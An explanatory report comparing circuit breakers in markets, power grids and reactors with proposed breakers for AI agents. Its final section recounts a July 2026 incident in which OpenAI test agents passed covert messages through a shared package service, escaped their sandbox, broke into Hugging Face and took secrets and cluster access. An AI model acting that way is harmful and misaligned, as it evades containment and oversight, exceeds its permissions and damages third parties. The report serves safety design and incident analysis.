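After the flash crash, the exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual securities. The current version, called limit up-limit down, prevents trades outside a band around a security's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for five minutes.

This system faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy caused heavy selling before US markets opened. The new breakers tripped 1,278 times that day. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that E-mini futures had already fallen by their 5% limit before share trading began at 9:30 a.m. Exchange-traded funds were especially badly affected. Each fund represents a basket of securities, and traders normally keep its price close to the basket's value by buying whichever is cheaper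 and selling the other. That morning, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of the securities in the funds' baskets from trading at the NYSE's opening. Traders had no current prices for those securities, and fund prices dropped rapidly.

An SEC commissioner estimated that funds accounted for about 85% of the day's halts, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that 327 funds were affected, so each halted about three times on average. These repeated halts suggest that trading resumed before the problem was resolved. A five-second pause was enough in May 2010 because buyers were available and needed a moment to respond. In August 2015, the missing prices were for securities other than the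 funds, and pausing a fund did not open trading in those securities.

The delayed openings cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, whose stocks trade on another exchange, was also extremely volatile. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that differences in when and how the exchanges responded made the day worse. Similar differences had caused concern in 2010.

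### China's four-day breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market reached both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after the opening. Regulators withdrew the breaker that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days, finds that the halts delayed the process by which trading settles on a price, contributed to volatility and speculation, and did not stabilise the market.

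The likely reason is that traders saw the halt coming. Nobody can sell during a halt, so investors who have borrowed money to buy shares risk being stuck with growing losses. As the market nears the trip point, they have more reason to sell immediately, and their sales push prices closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's second halt was easy to anticipate because only two percentage points separated the 15-minute pause from closure for the day, compared with 13 points between the first and last US limits.

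The reproduction number from the previous section shows how a breaker could cause its own trip. Suppose bad news directly lowers an index by 3%, and each 1% fall leads to sales that lower it by another 0.5%. The total fall is 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6%, which would not trip a breaker set at 7%. Now suppose fear of a halt makes investors sell more readily, so that each 1% fall leads to another 0.6%. The total fall is then 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5%, so the breaker halts a market that would have stopped falling at 6% without it. The numbers are invented, and fear of a halt would probably change real investors' behaviour only near the limit.

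Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, studied the effect by comparing a model market in which investors anticipate a possible halt with the same market without a breaker. In the model, the breaker drastically raised price volatility near the trip point, sharply increased trading, and made large falls more likely relative to large rises. Their tests on market data supported these predictions. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in a draft with the same title, state that having a breaker makes the market more likely to reach the price that trips it.

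In this model, a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on why they trade, according to the working-paper abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt prevents useful transactions if people trade mainly to share risk, but it can be beneficial if they trade mainly on irrational speculation. Real markets include both kinds of trading, in proportions that are hard to measure.

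Direct evidence also comes from China, where individual shares have daily price limits in addition to any market-wide breaker. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that hit their upper limit during the market's collapse. On one of several measures, the pull of that limit became six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of tripping the breaker. This suggests that two protective rules can reinforce each other's side effects, though the result comes from a small group of shares.

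Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found evidence against the magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange, which switches a share to a short auction when its price reaches a limit. Traders did not rush to trade before the limit was reached, and prices near the limit tended to move back from it. Traders in China may have had more reason to hurry because they expected the market to close, whereas traders in Spain could still sell in the auction. The Spanish result suggests that the magnet effect depends on the design of the halt. It does not refute Chen and colleagues, who modelled halts that stop trading altogether.

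What trips the breaker may also matter. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another mathematical study, also finds that a breaker tied to a price level attracts the price to that level. In its model, the side effects are weaker when the breaker acts on volatility instead. Such a design may be harder to test on real markets, because halts happen only during unusual price movements and researchers have to separate the effect of the halt from the effect of whatever triggered it.

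### Load shedding and the blackout of August 2003

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and the frequency of its alternating current shows how closely the two match. In North America the frequency should be 60 hertz. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. Running too slowly can damage generators, so they disconnect below a certain frequency. That reduces supply again and the frequency falls further. Without intervention, this loop can black out an entire grid.

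Automatic load shedding interrupts the loop by disconnecting customers. Relays, devices that measure electrical quantities and open switches, cut off preselected blocks of demand as the frequency falls below successive limits. Because the frequency is nearly the same throughout a connected grid, every relay can detect the emergency locally and act without instructions from a control room. Grids can also split into separate areas, which is called islanding. An island survives only if its generators can roughly match its demand, and a split in the wrong place can leave one area with too much power and another with far too little.

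On 9 August 2019, a wind farm and a gas power station in Britain lost output almost simultaneously after a lightning strike, and the grid's frequency dropped from 50 hertz to 48.8. Automatic load shedding cut off about 1.1 million customers, roughly 5% of demand, and the rest of the grid kept running. They had power again within about 45 minutes. But protective relays had made the shortage worse by automatically disconnecting small generators in response to the disturbance. Some trains also shut down when the frequency fell, and passengers waited for hours because some of the trains needed a technician to restart them.

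Protective equipment played a much larger part in the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its final report on the blackout in 2004. That afternoon in 2003, an alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, the utility responsible for part of Ohio's grid, and its operators did not realise they were no longer receiving warnings. Over the next two hours, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees, and relays correctly disconnected them because each had a real fault. Their power then moved to the remaining lines.

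The decisive disconnection came at 4:06 p.m., on a line called Sammis-Star that had no fault. Its relay detected faults by dividing voltage by current. A short circuit produces a low voltage and a high current, so the result, called the apparent impedance, drops. A heavily loaded line on a weakened grid can produce the same reading. If the voltage falls by 10% while the current doubles, the apparent impedance falls by 55%. The relay on Sammis-Star also served as a backup for faults on more distant lines, which made it sensitive to smaller drops. It measured the impedance accurately and disconnected the line, which was only overloaded.

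The loss of Sammis-Star forced power onto other lines, whose relays then disconnected them. The cascade spread across several states and Ontario within about seven minutes, and more than 500 generating units shut down. Nearly every relay protected its own equipment, so the grid suffered little physical damage, which helped engineers restart it. But each relay protected only one line, and disconnected it regardless of how that would affect the others.

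The task force found that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed could have averted the blackout. The eventual loss was about 61,800 megawatts, roughly 40 times as much. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to disconnect demand in that area when the voltage fell, and its operators did not do it by hand because they did not know how serious the situation was. Systems that disconnect demand when frequency falls operated later in the cascade, in areas that had separated from the rest of the grid, but by then many of those areas had lost too much generation to recover.

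### Scram and the heat that remains

In a nuclear reactor, R is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. At steady power it equals 1. Most neutrons appear immediately after a fission, but a fraction of a percent appear seconds later. As long as the chain reaction needs these delayed neutrons to keep growing, an R of 1.001 takes tens of seconds to double the power, which gives operators and control systems time to act. A generation of neutrons in a typical water-cooled reactor lasts about one ten-thousandth of a second, so if all neutrons appeared immediately, the same R would multiply the power by about 22,000 in one second, too fast for any mechanical device to respond.

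An emergency shutdown, or scram, inserts control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and bring R well below 1. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. If the electricity fails, the magnets release the rods and gravity pulls them in within a few seconds. This design is fail-safe because a fault in the breaker's power supply trips the breaker.

A reactor keeps producing heat after a scram stops the chain reaction, because fission leaves behind unstable atoms that continue to decay. Immediately after the scram, this decay produces between 6 and 7% of the reactor's full heat output. This falls to a little over 1% after an hour and about half a percent after a day. For a reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts, half a percent is still 15 megawatts, so pumps must keep cooling the core. The scram at Three Mile Island in 1979 worked within seconds, but operators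 misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors also shut down as intended when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and all three cores melted.

At Chernobyl, the shutdown mechanism added to the danger. On 26 April 1986, the operators of Unit 4 were running a test at low power with almost all the control rods withdrawn. Each rod had a section of graphite below its absorbing section. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with a column of water beneath it. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed this water out of the lower core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the first part of the movement increased reactivity there, which means it raised R. The absorbing sections needed nearly 20 seconds to reach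 their final position.

The power surged within seconds of the operators pressing the shutdown button, and explosions destroyed the reactor. In its revised report on the accident, *INSAG-7* (1992), the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group could not establish for certain what began the surge, but judged that inserting the rods probably contributed decisively. Boiling water had also increased reactivity, because in this type of reactor steam absorbs fewer neutrons than the water it replaces. Engineers had measured the rods' effect in 1983 at another plant of the same design, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know of it.

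The same button would have shut the reactor down safely if more rods had already been partly inserted. The shutdown system could therefore have passed a test in normal operation and still been dangerous in an emergency. After the accident, engineers changed the rods and made them move faster.

### Stops that need a sequence

Perez distinguishes a simple stop, such as the button on an escalator, from the shutdown of a process plant, whose parts must stop in the right order. Many chemical reactions release heat. To stop one, operators usually cut off the supply of ingredients but keep the cooling and the stirrer running until the contents of the vessel have reacted or cooled. If they switched off everything at once, heat would build up and speed up the reaction, which would release still more heat. The emergency button therefore starts a programme that closes some valves, opens others and leaves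 certain pumps on. Attackers have targeted the controllers that run such programmes, as with the Triton malware in 2017.

A 1976 accident near the Italian town of Seveso shows that shutting down equipment in the wrong order can be dangerous. Workers at a chemical plant interrupted a batch because the plant was closing for the weekend. They turned off the heating and the stirrer and left the mixture in the vessel without cooling it. According to the usual explanation, heat stored in the upper wall of the vessel warmed the surface of the liquid, where a slow reaction began and gradually accelerated. The plant looked safely shut down for hours, but more than six hours after the interruption the pressure burst a safety disc, and a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, drifted over nearby towns.

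### What carries over to AI

These cases support some of the hopes for AI circuit breakers. A brief halt can end a feedback loop even while its original cause continues, as it did in the flash crash. A small planned loss can also prevent a far larger one, as load shedding did in Britain in 2019. But these successes relied on conditions that often don't hold for AI agents.

| System | What operators measure | Safe state | Who is responsible |
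|---|---|---|---|
| Share market | Prices | Trading suspended, orders still open to change | The exchange |
| Power grid | Frequency, voltage and current | Supply and demand balanced, some customers cut off | The grid operator in each area |
| Nuclear reactor | Neutron levels, temperature and pressure | Chain reaction stopped, core cooled | The licensed plant operator |
| AI agents | No agreed quantity | Depends on the task in progress | Often several developers, hosts and users |

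Frequency is the best of these measurements because it reflects the balance of the whole grid and any substation can read it. No known quantity does this for a population of AI agents. Designers could count messages or transactions, but such counts can mislead. In the flash crash, the fund's algorithm sold more when volume was high, although much of that volume came from computers passing the same contracts back and forth. Even with an accurate measurement, the relay on Sammis-Star could not distinguish an overload from a short circuit. A breaker for AI agents would have similar difficulty telling whether a surge of activity was a runaway loop or a busy day.

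The safe state is even harder to specify. A stock exchange can suspend trading and keep everyone's orders, because its rules define what an unfinished trade is. An agent stopped after moving half the records in a database, or after booking a flight but not the hotel, could leave things worse than if it had finished, as with the interrupted batch at Seveso. It can also leave behind queued requests and scheduled jobs, which are comparable to the heat that remains in a reactor after shutdown. The EU AI Act's stop requirement calls for a halt in a safe state, but, as Perez notes, the Act does not specify that state.

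Even the older industries did not always have a single responsible operator. Their worst failures came where responsibility was divided, between exchanges with different rules in 2010 and 2015, and between owners of connected grids in 2003. Control over AI agents is usually divided further, among the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, and the people who use it. Perez points out that stopping an agent at one of these points may leave its activity running at another. An AI circuit breaker that spans several companies would therefore resemble the halts that worked poorly more than the pause that worked well, which covered a single futures market.

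Perez also tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 reported incidents, using rules he had fixed beforehand. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agentic systems, and mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms. The 80% may be too high, since incidents that are stopped early are less likely to become public reports. But the result for agents is a reason to doubt that companies can simply copy a market rule, because an exchange can already stop every trade on its platform.

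AI agents might also produce a magnet effect. If a shopping agent can find out that the marketplace will pause when too many agents switch supplier, it has a reason to buy before the pause, and many agents doing so would cause the surge that trips the breaker. This is a conjecture from markets, where traders or the people who program their systems want to avoid being trapped. Agents without that incentive might not react at all. If they did, a marketplace could follow the Spanish exchange's example and collect the agents' requests to settle together at intervals, instead of refusing them, so that an agent would gain little by rushing.

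## How is a breaker for AI agents designed, and when should it trip?

Designing a breaker for AI agents means choosing which signal to measure, at what value to trip, what to cut, what state to leave the system in, and what test it must pass before reset. Software engineers have a standard design for a simpler problem, a service that stops responding, and developers of AI agents have begun to copy it.

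### Closed, open and half-open

In the standard software pattern, a breaker sits between a program and a service it depends on. As in electrical wiring, "closed" means the circuit is complete, so requests pass through. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), which credits the pattern to Nygard (2007), gives each of an agent's tools its own breaker. When a tool has clearly failed, its breaker opens and requests go to other tools. After a fixed cooldown, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one trial request through. If that request fails, the breaker opens again. If it succeeds, the breaker closes, but traffic returns gradually over several successful calls to avoid swamping a tool that has just recovered.

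The cooldown prevents "flapping", in which a breaker opens and closes repeatedly while the fault persists. The funds that halted about three times each in August 2015 had much the same problem. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents on small language models, keeps a separate breaker for each provider, so one failing service doesn't disable the others.

These breakers protect an agent from a faulty service. In a cascade, the services may all be working, and the problem is how the agents use them. If thousands of shopping agents kept switching suppliers, a breaker that counted errors would stay closed because every purchase would succeed. A breaker against loss of control can use the same three states, but it needs to trip on a signal other than service errors.

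### Choosing a signal

Some designs look for signs that a single agent is stuck or straying. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which covers agents that maintain computing infrastructure, the breaker opens when an agent repeatedly fails to repair the same component, repeatedly requests actions that the policy forbids, or makes a change that does not improve the reading that prompted it. The incident then goes to a person. Checking whether a change helped can catch a slow, fruitless loop that a limit on volume would miss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists four triggers: an exhausted budget, a spike in attempts to act outside the agent's permitted scope, a high rate of tool errors, and unusual behaviour. It also describes a breaker that suspends a whole class of agents at once.

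The shopping agents would pass nearly all of these checks, since each stays within its budget and permissions. Their loop is visible only when the agents are observed together. *CASPIAN* (2026), a study of attacks that cascade through groups of agents, finds that earlier work mostly examined attack outcomes, anomalies in individual messages, or the fixed structure of the network, and paid less attention to how a cascade spreads while the agents are running.

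*Distributional AGI Safety*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in December 2025, proposes indicators for a whole economy of agents. These include a surge in transactions, one group monopolising a resource, and the rate at which agents create new tools. The last is less obvious, but new tools can give agents abilities that nobody considered when setting the limits. The paper adds separate triggers for a sudden jump in what the agents can do collectively, such as one agent creating many others or a spike in success on benchmark tasks. Crossing one would quarantine the agents involved and cap their resources. In an emergency, the market's operators could also disable whole classes of functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

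The breaker's first tier raises transaction costs for particular agents or sub-markets, which alone could stop a loop. If a higher charge deterred a quarter of the responses in the earlier example, R would fall from 1.2 to 0.9, and the loop would die out without a halt. This works only if the agents respond to cost, and an agent spending a careless owner's money may not.

*Distributional AGI Safety* also proposes hiding the details of the monitoring systems from the agents to keep them from gaming those systems. That might weaken the magnet effect seen in share markets, at least until the agents learned from experience where the limits were. Its description of the breakers gives no threshold values. The paper is about a future, much larger network of agents and calls for prototypes of agent markets, starting with narrow and controllable uses.

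### Tests in simulation

Researchers have started to test parts of such designs. *MI9* (2025) is a framework that monitors agents and contains them in graduated steps. Its evaluation used records of agent behaviour generated by a language model, in more than 1,000 synthetic scenarios according to *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026). A test on such records can show whether the rules recognise a dangerous pattern, but not whether tripping the breaker would stop agents that keep reacting to one another in a loop.

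In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) came closer to that. They gave three language models 108 market situations each, asked for a decision three times per situation, and recorded how often each model bought or sold. They then used those frequencies as trading probabilities in a simulated market, where hundreds of agents, each managing 300 shares, traded every four minutes. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value.

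In one scenario, a large seller outside the group of agents sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. The sale alone lowered the price by 9.2% before the price recovered. With 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model, the price fell by 17.3%, because those agents tended to sell when the price was dropping and their position was already losing money. This was a small accidental cascade, since nobody had attacked the agents and they were all doing their ordinary job.

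Wang and Saxena then added a breaker that froze new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell in one minute by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement. The breaker tripped without using a language model. It brought the fall back to 9.2%, the same as without the agents. In another scenario, a fake headline made the agents sell, and the same breaker reduced the average fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%.

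A simulated version of the limit up-limit down rule, which US exchanges use for individual shares, did much worse. After the fake headline, it did not pause trading in any of 300 runs. The rule compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes. Because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, the average fell along with the price. A breaker for AI agents that compares activity with a recent average could fail in the same way, since a loop that builds steadily also raises the average.

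What happened after a limit tripped also made a large difference. When a 3% loss barred an agent from further trading, the agents no longer deepened the crash. When the agent's shares were sold instead, the price collapsed by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. So a breaker should stop the kind of action that drives the feedback loop and must not add more of it. In the shopping market, automatically moving customers away from an overloaded supplier would be the equivalent of those forced sales.

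These results are encouraging for breakers, but the simulated market favoured them. The share had a constant true value, so buyers were always ready to return after a freeze. The agents also followed recorded probabilities that ignored the possibility of a halt, so the experiment could not have produced a magnet effect. A check on the method supports the simulation of the crash more than the simulation of the breakers' effect. In that check, one of the models made every decision live during the ten minutes after the headline, and 200 agents crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with recorded probabilities.

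### Setting the trip point

A sensitive breaker acts early but also halts systems that are working normally. Even a very low error rate can cause many needless halts, because the breaker checks constantly. A breaker that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If one check in 100,000 wrongly indicates an emergency, each site has about five needless halts a year, and a company with 200 sites has about three a day.

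False trips do more damage when real emergencies are rare. Suppose a site has one real runaway loop every ten years and the breaker always catches it. Over those ten years, the breaker would also trip about 53 times by mistake. Staff would quickly learn that a halt is almost certainly a false alarm, and they would be tempted to reset the breaker without checking or to raise the trip point until the false alarms stopped.

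Requiring two signals to agree can greatly reduce needless halts. If each signal is wrong once in 1,000 checks, either one alone would cause more than 500 needless halts a year. If their errors are also independent, both are wrong together once in a million checks, or about once every two years. The gain depends on that independence, as the following calculation shows.

| When one signal is wrong, how often the other is wrong too | Needless halts per site per year |
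|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time (independent) | 0.5 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 10% | 53 |
| Always | 526 |

Signals for AI agents could easily be correlated. The number of transactions and the amount of money spent both rise on a busy shopping day, so tracking both adds little information. Using several language models as monitors may not solve the problem. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Combining measurements that fail for different reasons would be better. In the shopping market, a breaker could track how often customers switch suppliers and what share of customers leave a supplier and return the same day. A sale would increase switching, but it wouldn't normally send customers back and forth.

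Requiring agreement also makes the breaker miss more real emergencies. If each signal independently detects 95% of them, both detect the same emergency only about 90% of the time. Waiting for several alarming readings in a row delays the halt. Activity in the earlier example grew about ninefold per minute, so even one check a minute is slow for such a loop. Checking every five seconds would catch it sooner, but with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 checks, it would cause about 63 needless halts a year instead of five, if the errors stayed independent.

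Wang and Saxena measured this trade-off in their simulated market. In hours without a shock, the breaker halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times an hour on average. Over a year of normal US trading hours, that would come to nearly 1,000 needless halts for a single share. Raising the trip point from three standard deviations to five lowered the rate to 0.2 an hour. With this looser setting and the loss limits in place, the agents still added no more than 1.5 percentage points to any fall, so the more sensitive setting had provided little extra protection.

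The rate also depended on the model. Agents based on a Gemini model traded more in calm hours because they bought after small falls. The same breaker halted them 2.4 times an hour when set to trip at three standard deviations and 1.5 times an hour at five. A trip point that suits one model may therefore be wrong for the next, and a routine model update could change the number of false alarms.

Tiered responses are the best answer to much of this, because a false alarm does little harm when the response is mild. A marketplace could briefly slow the fastest agents when either of two signals is alarming, and pause all trading only when both are. If the signals were independent, checked every minute, and each wrong once in 1,000 checks, the marketplace would impose about three needless slowdowns a day and one needless pause every two years.

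### Automatic or human triggering

Having a person check each alarm before the breaker acts could prevent many needless halts, but people often don't stop things even when they have been trained to and the rules require it. Pilots, for example, are supposed to abandon a landing and go around if the approach is unstable. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that found they do so in only about 3% of cases. Many of the remaining approaches presumably end in a safe landing, so pilots would learn that going around is unnecessary. People overseeing AI agents would learn a similar lesson from a long run of false alarms. Perez also points out that people's attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs intervention.

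After riders near Boston ignored an escalator's stop button and a man died, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. This single case suggests that reminders can get people to stop a machine much faster. Two minutes would still be too slow for the example loop, where activity grows about 80-fold in that time.

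Waiting for an AI model to decide can be too slow as well. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for AI trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without first running the language model. One design took more than four minutes to reach a decision. The breaker has to run on simple rules outside the model, which also means a confused model can't stop it from tripping.

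People should still be able to trip the breaker, since they may notice something that no sensor measures. But unlike an escalator's stop button, which anyone can press, a manual stop for AI agents needs a reliable check of who is using it. Perez recounts an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

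A sensible design automates disconnections that are urgent and easy to reverse, and leaves reconnection to people, who then have time to think. The case for automatic disconnection weakens as the harm it causes increases, which is why Gruetzemacher mostly rules out breakers for the most serious class of incident.

### What to cut, and what to leave behind

A selective cut leaves more of the system running than a full stop does. *Airlock* (2026) tests both on teams of agents, with predictions registered in advance. In one test, the agents ran a home service in which contaminated data could lead to an unwanted command to a lamp. The selective cut prevented every such command, and the service still answered at least 90% of requests. Stopping the whole team left every request unanswered. So did quarantining every agent that might be affected, except in one run where an early alert blocked the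 contaminated data before an agent read it. In another test, where rogue behaviour spread between agents, both quarantine and the selective cut contained it in every run, and the selective cut preserved more of the agents' work in one condition.

Not all of *Airlock*'s predictions held. Its selective cut also depends on tracing which agents the contamination has reached, which is possible when agents pass data to one another. Tracing would be much harder in the shopping market, where a shared price connects everyone and there is no message to trace. The operator there would probably have to slow or pause all switching.

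Tripping the breaker leaves some of an agent's work half done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that every tool whose effects are reversible should come with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking, and that the agent's specification should name that action. The breaker could then undo a step automatically instead of leaving it to a person. For example, it could cancel a flight if the agent had not yet booked the hotel, but it could not undo an email that somebody has already read. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds that stopping one agent is not enough if it has delegated parts of its task, so the system must keep track of every process the agent has started elsewhere.

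Permissions can also outlast a halt. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each human approval to one exact action and gives it an expiry time. An agent that restarts after a long halt therefore can't use an old approval for a different action, or for one that made sense only before the incident.

### The fail-safe default

A breaker can fail, or someone can tamper with it, so Gruetzemacher wants disconnection to be the default, much as a reactor's control rods drop when the power fails. One way to do this would be to give agents permissions that expire after a few seconds and have the breaker renew them only while its readings are normal. If the breaker crashed or its sensor stopped reporting, the permissions would expire and the agents would lose access.

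The Triton malware compromised the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Otherwise, the compromise might have gone unnoticed.

The drawback is that every fault in the breaker halts the system. A site that already has five needless halts a year would have nine if the sensor also failed four times a year. Anyone who can jam the sensor can also stop the system at will.

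Disconnecting an agent may not undo the harm it has caused, and in some cases disconnection is itself dangerous. Perez describes a hypothetical agent that controls a country's energy allocation and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, and capacity would take days to return. If an agent controls the cooling of a chemical reactor, cutting it off could cause an accident. The default in such cases should be to transfer control to a simpler automatic system or to trained staff, and to disconnect the agent as part of that transfer. Operators should confirm that such a fallback exists before connecting the agent, because without one the breaker has no safe state to fail to.

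### Deciding when to reset

The standard software breaker closes after a successful trial request. For a loop among agents, one quiet trial is weak evidence of safety. In the earlier example, the chain started by a single action had about a 63% chance of dying out even though R was 1.2, so most single trials would make a dangerous system look safe. In the same system, ten separate trials would all die out only about 1% of the time.

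Trials also test only the connections that are open at the time. The cut in that example reduced each agent's contacts from 6 to 4 and R to 0.8, so trials at that stage would all die out. Restoring the fifth contact would raise R to 1, and restoring the sixth would return it to 1.2. The operator therefore has to repeat the trials as connections return. Before restoring them all, the operator also has to change something else, such as how readily the agents respond to one another, or the loop will return. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until operators have verified that the threat is gone.

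*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues that a system should never loosen its own limit in response to a violation, because an adversary could provoke repeated violations and widen the limit each time. An accidental loop could have the same effect if a breaker loosened its limit after every trip. The paper allows only two ways to relax a limit: a person can change it, or the system can learn slowly from accumulated evidence. Leaving a limit alone indefinitely isn't safe either, as the outdated US market limits of 1998 showed, so somebody has to review limits regularly, even when nothing has tripped.

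## Where can a company or laboratory place breakers?

A company that runs AI agents can cut them off at several points, from the model that chooses each action to the computers that carry it out. Each cut stops different things and leaves others running. For a single organisation, Gruetzemacher lists automated kill switches, sandboxes, rate limiters on autonomous decisions, and checkpoints where a person has to approve an action. Only the kill switch is a breaker in the strict sense, because the rest apply all the time. His list doesn't cover where in a company's systems to put them.

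The most detailed evidence on where to place breakers comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI eventually imposed shutoffs at almost every point it could, but most of them came after the intrusion had ended.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. But the agents shared one service for installing software packages, and they began using it to leave each other messages. An experimental research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate did most of what followed.

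Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the agents' side of the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they describe such agents as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of what the company noticed, and when, comes from OpenAI itself.

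| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | After an alert, on-call staff advised that the test run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | OpenAI found the service compromised, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
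| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the agents |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Lost their accounts and message boards | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, blocked new runs and cut network access |

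Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to separate real security signals from daily noise, and this system flagged the compromise. Staff closed the weakness, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, but they could not stop the agents because they did not know whose agents they were. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

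Meanwhile the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal systems. The alert on 19 July concerned this activity and gave no sign that Hugging Face was involved. A day later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

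It is not entirely clear what ended the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Activity on the message board fell sharply towards the end of the next day. The loss of those runs may have weakened the attack as much as Hugging Face's response did.

### What each cut stops

The table gives typical speeds for a system whose operators have prepared the cut. Without preparation, finding what to stop can take much longer than stopping it.

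| Place | What stops | Typical speed | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inference (computing the model's outputs) | Every new decision by agents that use the model | Seconds | Programs the agents have already started, and copies of the model elsewhere |
| The program that runs the agent | One agent or group of agents | Seconds, or at the next step | Background jobs and all other agents |
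| Credentials and tools | Particular actions, such as payments | At the next use, or when the credential expires | The agent, which may look for another route |
| Task queue | New tasks | Immediate | Tasks already under way |
| Links between agents | Spread from one agent to another | At the next message | Each agent's own work, and any link nobody has found |
| Network | Contact with outside systems | Seconds | Agents inside the network, and anything they left outside it |
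| Computing cluster | Everything on those machines | Seconds to minutes | Other clusters and stored files |
| Training run | Further learning | Seconds to minutes | Models already trained |

Stopping inference is the most thorough way to stop an agent, since it can't decide anything without its model. But it can also cut off users who weren't the target. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

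A company that wants to stop inference completely also has to know about every copy of the model it is running. By 23 July, staff at OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model and closely related models was shut down. They then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. Even a complete stop does not end processes the agents have already started. The agents had installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Without the model, no new commands would have arrived, but the program would have kept checking until somebody removed it.

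A cut in the program that runs the agent is more selective. This program passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results, so a company can use it to end one test without stopping its products. OpenAI made its first cut here on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud store and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. OpenAI is now developing tools that find and halt tests by workload, type of agent or task, which suggests its staff had no quick way to do so in July.

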